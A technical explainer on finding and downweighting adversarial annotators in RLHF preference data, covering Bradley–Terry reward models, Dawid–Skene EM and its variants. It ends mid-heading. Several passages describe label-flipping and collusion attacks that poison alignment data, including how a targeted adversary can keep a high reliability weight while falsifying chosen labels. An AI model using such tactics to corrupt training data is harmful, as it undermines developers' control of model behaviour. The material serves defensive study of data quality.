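# Detecting and Downweighting Adversarial Annotators in Preference Data

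## Preference data and the ways annotators can deviate

Preference data are records of judgments about which of two responses from an AI system is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments, mostly from paid workers, and use them to train language models to give the kind of answers people prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator is the person, account or model that supplies the judgments, and a preference label is one annotator's statement of which response is better. Some annotators click without reading. Others may lie to change how the finished system behaves. Researchers have developed various statistical methods for finding such annotators or limiting their influence, many of them originally for crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of strangers label images or documents for small payments. Most of these methods look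 for annotators who disagree with the rest, which is a problem because honest annotators also disagree.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public preference dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the label consists only of this preference. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

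To turn many such choices into a training signal, developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, this comes to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 annotators in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, and no number of labels can distinguish the two pairs.

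To fit the model, the developer starts from the labels and looks for the scores that make them most probable. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, the developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trains the whole network on batches of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula, so bad labels harm it too.

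False reports from a minority of annotators can shrink or reverse the fitted gap between two responses' scores. Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair and 73 choose A. The fitted gap is ln(73/27), about 0.99. If ten of those 73 report B instead, the gap falls to ln(63/37), about 0.53. If 24 do, the gap changes sign. Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for one pair. A reward model generalises from similar comparisons, so false labels on one topic can also change the scores of responses that no annotator read.

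### The label table

The methods all start from a table with one row per annotator and one column per comparison. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) uses a typical encoding, with +1 for one answer, −1 for the other, and 0 where the worker gave no label. Most entries are 0 because asking every annotator about every item would cost far too much (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*).

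A table of preference labels, with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison, has more empty cells than most annotation tables. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares several public datasets. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 annotators, with a median of 19 comparisons each and only one annotator per prompt, so only one in 1,500 cells is filled. Agreement between two PRISM annotators therefore can't be measured directly, and the best available check is to compare each annotator's choices with what a model predicts from everyone else's. HH, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but the public version does not record who gave which label, so nobody can examine an individual annotator's choices. Zhang and colleagues built their own dataset, Community Alignment, partly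 to fill this gap. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

### Who departs from the majority

In the small hypothetical table below, every annotator has labelled the same eight comparisons. In the first four, one answer is plainly better. Comparisons 5 and 6 depend on values, such as whether to console a grieving person in religious or secular terms. Comparisons 7 and 8 concern a product that somebody wants the trained model to recommend.

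| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | – |
| Careless | A | A | A | B | A | B | A | A | 6 of 8 |
| Random spammer | B | B | A | A | A | A | B | B | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed-answer spammer | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | 4 of 8 |
| Label flipper | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | 0 of 8 |
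| Colluder 1 | B | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | 4 of 8 |
| Colluder 2 | B | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | 4 of 8 |
| Targeted adversary | A | B | A | B | A | B | B | A | 6 of 8 |
| Dissenter | A | B | A | B | B | A | A | B | 6 of 8 |

Careless annotators are sincere but make mistakes, which fall anywhere in the row. A spammer's labels do not depend on the content. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, used the word for annotators who click at random. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) also counts people who repeat one answer throughout, and notes that some spammers are bots. A person who always clicks the left-hand response will agree with the majority about half the time if the platform shuffles the order. On a task where one label is much more common than the other, repeating one answer can produce a fairly high agreement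 rate, and Jagabathula and colleagues describe workers who choose the more common label for this reason.

An adversarial annotator chooses labels to influence the result, regardless of what they believe. The simplest case is the label flipper, who reports the opposite of their real judgment, so their labels are the reverse of the majority's. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats an annotator who can change only the label, not the prompt or responses, as arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data. Someone who flips every label is easy to spot when every annotator has labeled every comparison, but much harder to spot when each has labeled only 19 and no two have labeled the same one.

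Colluding annotators coordinate their labels. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates this with workers who all give the same randomly drawn label, adding more of them until they supply half of all labels. One colluder's labels look unremarkable on their own, and the evidence of collusion is their similarity to other annotators' labels. The contamination fraction is the share of annotators or labels that an adversary controls. As it nears one half, the majority is no longer a safe reference point.

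A targeted adversary answers honestly except on the items where a wrong answer serves their goal. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) defines a similar "complex" adversary who answers easy tasks correctly, avoids the right answer on harder tasks within their ability, and guesses at the rest. The paper tests only a simpler adversary. In preference data, the attacker can pick targets by topic. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites work in which flipping the labels on a small, well-chosen set of pairs steers the trained model towards a behaviour the attacker wants.

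The dissenter sincerely and repeatedly disagrees with the majority. Here the dissenter disagrees only on the two value questions, and so agrees with the majority 6 times out of 8, as do the careless annotator and the targeted adversary. The careless annotator's errors are scattered, which a statistician could notice with enough labels, but the dissenter's and the targeted adversary's disagreements both cluster by topic. The real difference between those two is their motive, which the table does not record.

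Real dissenters can be even harder to recognise, because the responses they compare may not include any that reflect their views. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models and found that in 60 to 80% of cases a set had no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first. A religious annotator choosing among four secular answers may well choose more or less arbitrarily, and the resulting labels would look like a random spammer's.

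Some published definitions make it even harder to separate dissenters from adversaries. Jagabathula and colleagues call a worker adversarial if their labels do not follow the probabilistic model that honest workers follow, and for subjective tasks they take the majority opinion as the true label. A dissenter whose "errors" all fall on one subject could easily meet that definition without intending to manipulate anything. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) states that it does not aim to penalise disagreement with the majority, yet its filter flags workers "in constant disagreement", and some dissenters fit that description.

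### Removing, downweighting and capping

An operator's options for handling a suspicious row are easiest to compare if each annotator has a weight w, which multiplies the contribution of their labels when the developer fits the reward model. Ordinary fitting uses w = 1 for everyone.

Removal sets the weight w to zero. Operators often do this before the main work begins, or based on annotators' responses to gold questions, which are test questions with answers fixed in advance. *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, by Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, describes gold questions as the most common defence against spam in crowdsourcing. Removal is right for a bot but severe for a dissenter, because it discards the dissenter's uncontroversial labels along with the unusual ones. Operators can also hold back the flagged rows and investigate them, an option that Jagabathula and colleagues leave open.

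Downweighting assigns each annotator a weight between zero and one, usually based on their reliability, which is the estimated probability that they give the label the model treats as correct. Without gold questions, reliability has to be estimated from agreement with other annotators. Misjudging an annotator does less harm than it would under removal, but a dissenter with a weight of 0.2 still loses most of their influence.

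Capping limits each annotator's total influence without requiring a judgment about who is adversarial. A simple version gives each label the weight w = min(1, c/n), where n is the number of labels its annotator has supplied and c is the cap. With c = 100, each label from a person with 400 labels counts as a quarter of a label, while labels from a person with 60 keep full weight. The cap applies equally to annotators who dissent. However, a colluder can avoid it by splitting the same 400 labels evenly across four accounts, so its value depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

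### Measuring success

A filter's accuracy in sorting good annotators from bad can be a very misleading measure of how well it works. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) uses DICES-350, a set of safety ratings in which each of 123 annotators judged all 350 items. Because only 19 of the annotators had been marked as spammers, a filter that removes nobody is 85% accurate.

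It is more informative to report the share of adversaries caught and the share of dissenters wrongly flagged as separate rates. A filter that catches 90% of adversaries but also flags 40% of dissenters may remove mostly honest annotators when dissenters outnumber adversaries.

Neither rate measures how far the filtered data is from the honest annotators' true distribution of views. Suppose honest annotators split 70 to 30 on a comparison, and the split after filtering is 85 to 15. The minority's share has halved, but a test that checks only the majority label would miss this because the label hasn't changed. Fleisig and colleagues use two measures that detect the change. Mean absolute error is the absolute difference between the average labels, here 0.15, averaged over all items. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers,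 where p is each answer's share among honest annotators and q is its share after filtering. The divergence is about 0.07 in this case, and it would be infinite if the filter removed the minority entirely.

All of these measures require knowing which annotators are adversaries and which are dissenters. Experimenters know this in simulations because they create the annotators, but there is little evidence of this kind for real people. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept the responses of known spammers and had several annotators per question. Neither dataset consists of pairwise preferences, and the spammer labels come from other researchers' quality checks, which may be wrong.

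### Whether there is one correct answer

An evaluation of any method should consider whether it assumes that each comparison has one correct answer, and how it treats annotators who sincerely disagree. The assumption is harmless when the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, because an annotator who prefers the out-of-date name has made a mistake, and discounting their label improves the data. Zhang and colleagues give a different example, the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith and others would like a secular one, and neither group is wrong. Statisticians call such real differences among honest annotators heterogeneity.

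Even before any filter is applied, the standard reward model ignores differences between annotators because, as Liu and colleagues note, the Bradley–Terry formula gives them all the same underlying scores. If seventy people would always choose the religious reply and thirty would always choose the secular one, the fitted gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A hundred people who all lean mildly towards the religious reply can produce the same gap. Removing the thirty makes the problem much worse, because with no contrary labels left, the best-fitting gap for that pair grows without limit.

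Whether this counts as a failure depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI's InstructGPT project largely fits the extension role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work on helpfulness and harmlessness did not filter annotators on agreement, though Anthropic banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne reads this work as using annotators for evidence.

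On the extension view, a dissenter is a poor proxy, so removing them is reasonable. Removing dissenters is also largely reasonable for a question about a medication dose, provided the majority is right. But if a developer recruits annotators to learn what a community finds offensive, dropping those who diverge discards some of the information the developer was trying to collect.

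## The Dawid–Skene model of annotator reliability

To weight annotators by reliability, an operator needs to know how often each one is right. That requires the correct answers, which are hard to infer without knowing whom to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once from the labels alone. They applied the method to medical histories, where several doctors question the same patient, their records differ, and the patient's true answer is unavailable. Crowdsourcing researchers later adopted the method, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) calls it the canonical annotator model. It assumes that every item has exactly one true answer, which causes most of its problems with dissenting annotators.

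### Hidden truths and confusion matrices

In the model, each item i has an unobserved true category z_i, and a share π_k of items belongs to category k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix θ_j, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the true category is k. The model assumes that annotators err independently given an item's true category, so one annotator's mistake doesn't change the probability that another makes the same mistake.

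In preference data, the items are comparisons with two categories, "A is better" and "B is better". If A is always the response on the left of the screen, an annotator who favors the left-hand response might have the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). This annotator is right 90% of the time when the left-hand response is better and 60% of the time when it is worse.

Write y_ij for the label that annotator j gave to item i. The probability of the whole label table is then

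L(π, θ) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij),

where the last product covers only the annotators who labelled item i. The sum is there because the truth is unknown. It adds up the probability of the observed labels under each possible truth, weighted by how common that truth is.

If the operator knew π and θ, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each answer is correct. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case where the result overturns a majority. Three annotators label an item 1, 1 and 2, and only 20% of items belong to category 1. If the true category is 1, the probabilities of these three labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it is 2, they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The products are 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives category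 1 a probability of 0.11.

### Expectation-maximization

The operator does not know π and θ, so Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the true answers and using those estimates to update π and θ. It usually starts from the vote shares. For example, if three of five annotators chose A, the initial probability of A is 0.6. Some versions start from the majority answer and treat it as certain.

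The maximization step, or M-step, takes the current probabilities q_i(k) that item i belongs to category k and computes

π_k = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_j(k, l) = Σ_{i: y_ij = l} q_i(k) / Σ_i q_i(k),

where N is the number of items and both sums for θ_j cover only the items that j labelled. This is ordinary counting with fractions. An item with a 0.9 probability of being an A counts as nine-tenths of an A item and one-tenth of a B item.

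The expectation step, or E-step, then applies Bayes' rule with the new estimates:

q_i(k) = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij).

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may not reach the highest possible value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that the likelihood can have several peaks, and different starting points can lead to different ones.

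### One accuracy per annotator

If the platform shuffles the order of the responses, neither category is special, and a simpler version often suffices. The one-coin model gives each annotator a single accuracy p, the same whichever answer is true. An annotator who votes for A then multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p), and one who votes for B divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

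ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln(π_A/π_B) + Σ_j s_ij ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)),

where s_ij is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. EM has become a weighted vote, in which each annotator's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Accuracy p | Weight ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

The weights rise steeply near the top, so one annotator with an accuracy of 0.99 outvotes three with 0.8, whose weights sum to 4.16. A random spammer has an accuracy of one half, so their weight is zero. A label flipper's accuracy is below one half, so their weight is negative and their vote for A raises the probability of B. Passonneau and Carpenter note that someone who always gives the wrong answer to a two-way question is as informative as someone who always gives the right one. If errors are independent and the accuracies are correct, no other rule makes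 fewer mistakes on average than this weighted vote, a standard result that Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) restate in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

The weight depends only on how often an annotator errs, not on which comparisons they get wrong. In the eight-comparison table given earlier, the careless annotator, the targeted adversary and the dissenter each agreed with the majority six times out of eight. If the model starts from the majority labels, it gives all three an accuracy of 0.75 and a weight of 1.10. The targeted adversary keeps that weight even on the comparisons being attacked.

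### A vote that counts against the voter

The hypothetical table below shows how a negative weight arises. Five annotators judge ten comparisons. A stands for the majority's choice in each comparison, regardless of which side of the screen it appeared on.

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | 8 of 10 |
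| Tom | A | A | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | 8 of 10 |
| Lena | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | B | 8 of 10 |
| Omar | A | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | B | 8 of 10 |
| Ruth | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | A | 1 of 10 |

Ruth disagrees with the majority on the first nine comparisons. On the tenth, the other four annotators split 2–2, so Ruth's vote makes A the majority answer. Starting from the majority answers, the M-step gives each of the other four an accuracy of 0.8 and a weight of 1.39, and gives Ruth an accuracy of 0.1 and a weight of −2.20. In the E-step, with A and B equally common, the other four weights cancel on the tenth comparison, leaving only Ruth's. Because her weight is negative, her vote for A counts as evidence for B. The log-odds of A are −2.20, so the model reverses the majority answer, giving A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9.

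Lena and Omar voted for B on the tenth comparison, so their accuracies rise in further rounds while those of Ines and Tom fall. Ruth's accuracy drops to 0.014 in the next M-step, and the probability of B rises to 0.999. Eventually Ruth's accuracy reaches zero, Ines and Tom settle at 0.7, and Lena and Omar settle at 0.9. An accuracy of zero means an infinitely negative weight, so the model takes the opposite of Ruth's answer as the truth in every comparison.

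This is the right outcome if Ruth is a label flipper. But suppose all ten comparisons are between replies to grieving people, and Ruth sincerely prefers the kind of reply that most of the other annotators dislike. The labels are the same, so every number above is the same too. Removing Ruth would have left the tenth comparison tied, but the Dawid–Skene model counts Ruth's vote for A as evidence against A, which lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.1.

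The same can happen to larger groups. If 70 annotators always choose the religious reply and 30 always choose the secular one, EM initialised with the majority vote gives the 70 an accuracy of 1 and the 30 an accuracy of 0. The minority's votes then count as further evidence for the religious reply. The output may be near 1, but it is the probability that a single hidden truth favours the religious reply, not the share of people who prefer it.

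Reversal on this scale requires a dataset made up mostly of contested questions, because an annotator who dissents on only a few topics still has an accuracy above one half. Such datasets exist. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, give the example of texts about a war between two countries, where the two sides could disagree even about who is winning. If one country supplies most of the annotators, quality checks based on disagreement will eliminate the other country's view. A Dawid–Skene fit could go further and treat that view as evidence for the opposite answer.

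There is little evidence on how often a very low accuracy means that an annotator is deliberately flipping labels. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they had collected. If deliberate flipping is that rare, an operator who sees an estimated accuracy of 0.1 should probably first suspect a misread instruction or a sincere disagreement.

### Choosing between mirror images

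Ruth's accuracy came out low because EM started from the majority, but the labels fit the opposite conclusion equally well. If we swap A and B in every hidden truth and replace every accuracy p with 1 − p, every observed label is exactly as likely as before. An annotator who chose A with probability p when the truth was A still chooses A with probability p, but that choice now counts as an error. In this mirror image of the solution above, Ruth is right ten times out of ten, Ines and Tom three times, and Lena and Omar once. More labels would not show which solution is correct, because the two have equal likelihood on any table.

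Choosing between a solution and its mirror image requires an assumption, usually that annotators are better than chance on average. Starting from majority vote assumes this implicitly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues make it explicit in their one-coin algorithm, which reflects every estimate to the other side of chance if the average estimated accuracy is below chance. The condition is on average accuracy rather than the number of honest people, although it is often called an honest-majority assumption. Ninety-eight random spammers and three annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 satisfy it. A plain majority vote of these 101 people is right only about 60% of the time, because the spammers' random votes often outweigh those of the three experts. A vote weighted by the correct accuracies ignores the spammers and is right 97% of the time. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth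 from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves a general version by constructing a crowd with a majority of spammers in which majority voting never converges on the truth, while the Dawid–Skene estimator's error shrinks exponentially fast. A majority of flippers, however, pulls the average below one half, and EM then settles on the mirror image.

It may seem surprising that accuracies can be recovered at all without any correct answers. The information comes from how often pairs of annotators agree. Two annotators with accuracies p_a and p_b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

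p_a p_b + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b) = 1/2 + 2(p_a − 1/2)(p_b − 1/2).

With three annotators there are three such equations and three unknowns. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each product (p_a − 1/2)(p_b − 1/2) equals 0.09, so the accuracies are either all 0.8 or all 0.2, which are again mirror images. With only two annotators there is one equation for two unknowns, and an agreement rate of 68% fits accuracies of 0.8 and 0.8 as well as 0.68 and 1.

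Much preference data has too little overlap between annotators for the model to work. PRISM has one annotator per prompt. When A and B are equally common as true labels, a single label is A with probability one half regardless of the annotator's accuracy, so the likelihood is flat and EM cannot estimate that accuracy. The prompts in Community Alignment with ten or more annotators are far better suited to the method. An operator with too little overlap needs outside information. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two annotators, both language models. It started EM from 400 human-checked labels and biased the estimates towards high annotator accuracy.

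### Estimates of exactly 0 or 1

Ruth's estimated accuracy fell to zero because the likelihood has no term that penalizes extreme estimates. For the same reason, an annotator who has labelled three comparisons and agreed with the consensus each time gets an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, and can then overrule everyone else on the next comparison. This is a serious risk in preference data, where many people label only a few comparisons.

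The standard remedy is a prior, a probability distribution over accuracies representing what the operator believed before seeing the labels. Using a prior is often equivalent to adding imaginary labels to the real ones. Passonneau and Carpenter add a fraction of a label to each count. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, notes that flat priors reproduce Dawid and Skene's 1979 estimates, and suggests a prior that favours better-than-chance annotators over random or adversarial ones. With two categories, the suggested prior is equivalent to adding four correct labels to each row of the confusion matrix.

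In the five-annotator table with one accuracy per annotator, a prior of four extra correct labels raises Ruth's initial accuracy from 1/10 to 5/14, or 0.36. This lowers the first-round probability of B on the tenth comparison from 0.9 to 0.64. But EM still moves in the same direction, and it converges with Ruth's accuracy at about 0.29 and the probability of B at about 0.97. The prior keeps Ruth's weight finite, but her vote is still reversed. An operator who wants to rule out reversal has to do so directly, for example by replacing every negative weight with zero.

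### Colluders and copied errors

The model can treat agreement as evidence of accuracy because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty*, which uses a more elaborate model from the same family, says it identifies skilled and honest workers essentially by their tendency to agree with each other. But people who copy one another also agree. If one person with an accuracy of 0.8 submits the same answers from three accounts, the three votes have a combined weight of 4.16, and the model assigns their answer a probability of 0.985 when 0.8 is justified.

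Besides inflating the model's confidence, colluders can make a false explanation of the labels fit better than the correct one. Suppose three colluders toss one coin per comparison and all report the result, while ten honest annotators each have an accuracy of 0.8 and everyone labels every comparison. Under the correct explanation, the colluders label at random. The false explanation takes their shared label as the truth, so they appear perfect and the honest annotators appear random. It gains 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, in log-likelihood per comparison because it predicts all three colluders' labels exactly, but loses about 0.19 for each honest annotator, or 1.93 for ten. The false explanation therefore fits better, and collecting more comparisons increases its advantage. Outweighing three colluders takes eleven honest annotators.

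EM initialized from majority vote would probably still reach the correct solution here, because the honest annotators win most of the votes and EM converges to a nearby local maximum of the likelihood. It would succeed because of where it started, since an incorrect solution has a higher likelihood.

Language models that serve as annotators can make correlated errors without colluding. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes this to shared training data, model families and later training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect and compared ways of combining the judges' answers. Choosing the best judge from each of seven model families gave the equivalent of only 1.93 independent votes, so using different families did not make the judges independent. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, while majority vote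 scored 72.0%. Dawid–Skene did somewhat better than majority vote on AlphaNLI, which tests the choice of plausible explanations. These differences are small, but they show that Dawid–Skene can do worse than majority vote when its assumption of independent errors fails.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that adding judges cannot always remove the errors caused by assuming independence. In one of their constructions, each judge is individually better than random, and the judges agree strongly only when the true label is 1. They usually agree on 1, but on some of these items they nearly all vote 0. A method that assumes independence treats those votes as overwhelming evidence for 0, so its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges are added. A method that models the dependence learns that strong agreement in either direction indicates a 1, and its error rate goes to zero as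 judges are added. They also tested their dependence-aware method with six language models as judges of relevance, toxicity and summaries, and it outperformed the classical methods. Such a method requires even more overlap between annotators, because it has to estimate their dependence as well as their accuracies.

### What the variants change

Later researchers kept the hidden true label but changed other parts of the model. These changes affect dissenting annotators mainly through how the model treats annotators whose accuracy is at or below chance.

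Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, wanted to remove spammers without removing anyone informative. For a yes-or-no task, let α be the probability that an annotator answers yes when the truth is yes, and β the probability of answering no when the truth is no. A spammer's answers do not depend on the truth, so α = 1 − β. Their spammer score is

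S = (α + β − 1)²,

which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. The square makes it 1 for a perfect flipper as well, and Raykar and Yu intend this, since EM can reverse a flipper's labels. In the five-annotator table, the first-round accuracies give Ruth a score of 0.64 and the others 0.36 each, so Ruth ranks as the most informative person in the group. A dissenter who agrees with the majority about half the time has a score near 0 and looks like a spammer.

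The SpEM algorithm gives each annotator a prior centred on spamming and learns from the data how strongly to apply it. It removes annotators for whom the prior becomes very strong, then refits the model without them. In a simulation with five good annotators, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM detected almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary EM with a simple cut-off on α + β − 1 detected about 40%. The gain in label accuracy was smaller and appeared mostly when spammers made up over 70% of the crowd. When each annotator labelled only a few items, SpEM, EM and majority vote were about equally accurate.

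MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, replaces the confusion matrix with a hidden spamming variable. On each item, annotator j gives the true answer with probability t_j, and otherwise ignores the item and draws a label from a personal distribution ξ_j:

P(y_ij = l | z_i = k) = t_j · 1[l = k] + (1 − t_j) · ξ_j(l),

where 1[l = k] is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. If the spam labels are equally likely to be A or B, the annotator's accuracy is (1 + t_j)/2, which cannot fall below one half. More generally, a vote for A can never raise the probability of B. MACE therefore cannot exploit a flipper, but it cannot reverse a dissenter either. With evenly split spam labels, it would set Ruth's t to zero in the first round and leave the tenth comparison tied. That is still silencing, though it is less harmful than counting the vote backwards.

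GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula as

P(y_ij = z_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_j β_i)),

where α_j is now the annotator's ability and β_i is the item's easiness. The annotator's weight on the item is simply α_j β_i. Someone with an ability of 2 has an accuracy of 0.88 on an item with easiness 1, but only 0.55 on one with easiness 0.1. When otherwise reliable annotators split on a comparison, GLAD can explain this as difficulty, and it then penalises nobody much for being on the losing side. This helps occasional dissenters. Ability can still be negative, so someone in Ruth's position, who loses nine votes that look easy, still ends up with a reversed vote. GLAD also has no way to represent a comparison that everyone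 finds easy and on which two groups sincerely differ. Models such as NUTMEG address this by estimating a separate answer for each group.

On real data, the extra parameters help only when there are enough labels to estimate them. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* compared majority vote, Dawid–Skene and GLAD on RTE, a dataset about whether one text implies another. With two labels per item, majority vote was 76.9% accurate, Dawid–Skene 75.7% and GLAD 78.8%. With eight, the accuracies were 89.6%, 92.5% and 92.1%. On a dataset about the order of events, however, Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by five points with only two labels per item.

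Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed only EM's starting point. Their spectral method estimates annotators' accuracies from patterns of agreement, as in the three-annotator calculation above, and passes them to EM. They prove that, with enough annotators and items, a single round of EM then gives nearly the best possible estimates. In their simulation of 100 workers and 1,000 items, with each worker labelling about a fifth of the items, EM had an error rate of 7.64% from the spectral start and 7.65% from the majority-vote start, against 18.85% for majority vote alone. On five real datasets, the error rates from the two starts were also within about one percentage point of each other. The main benefits of the spectral start are speed and the theoretical guarantee, which does not cover very sparse tables.

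The one-coin version of the spectral start is also more vulnerable to collusion. It calibrates each annotator against the two others whose agreement with each other differs most from chance, so it tends to pick colluders who always match. If three colluders share a coin toss for each of many comparisons, the initial accuracy estimate is near 1 for every colluder and near one half for every honest annotator. This happens regardless of the number of honest annotators, as long as they make some mistakes.

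### Simulated adversaries

In simulations, Dawid–Skene helps most when some annotators flip their labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, majority vote was 81.2% accurate and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators raised majority vote to 85.4% and Dawid–Skene to 88.7%, so the adversaries had reduced accuracy by about four points under majority vote but only half a point under Dawid–Skene. A simpler rule that weighted votes by reliability did no better than majority vote at three labels per item.

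Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, tested much heavier contamination. They simulated 40 normal workers with an average accuracy of 60% and five experts with 85%, then added between 0 and 40 adversaries who were right 15% of the time. Unlike the 1979 procedure, their version of EM updates each worker's accuracy after every question instead of refitting the whole table. For each question, the system polls some of the available workers and computes the probability of each answer. It polls more workers until one answer is probable enough, and turns to the known experts if none ever is.

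EM and a Bayesian version that learns less from uncertain answers both kept their accuracy until adversaries made up around 35% of the pool. Beyond that, results varied widely from run to run. Weighting each vote by the worker's past rate of agreement with the consensus performed worst, falling below plain majority vote at around 30% adversaries. This is partly because an adversary with 15% agreement gets a weight of +0.15, which still pushes towards the wrong answer, whereas the log-odds weight is −1.73. Adversaries' agreement with the consensus also rises as they corrupt it.

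The 35% figure is a little higher than the averaging condition suggests. Ignoring differences in question difficulty, the average accuracy in this pool falls below one half once there are 17 adversaries, or 27% of all workers. The experts probably account for some of the difference, since Burke and Klein identified them to the system. Preference data rarely include a comparable group of known experts.

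The adversaries in both simulations were also the easiest kind for the model to handle, since each lied at a steady rate and independently of the others. An attacker who knows the method has no reason to behave that way. Someone who labels 95 ordinary comparisons correctly and five chosen ones falsely will have an estimated accuracy of about 0.95 if the consensus is right. Their weight is then 2.94, more than the combined weight of two annotators with an accuracy of 0.8, and it applies in full to the five false labels.

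## Reliability weights in training language models on preferences

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the table of labels, not the responses. This is a serious limit in preference data, where many comparisons have a single label. Researchers have therefore combined the model's hidden correct answers and annotator reliabilities with a model that scores the responses. The scores make it possible to compare annotators who have no comparisons in common. Reliability then means agreement with a model that is still in training.

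### Crowd-BT

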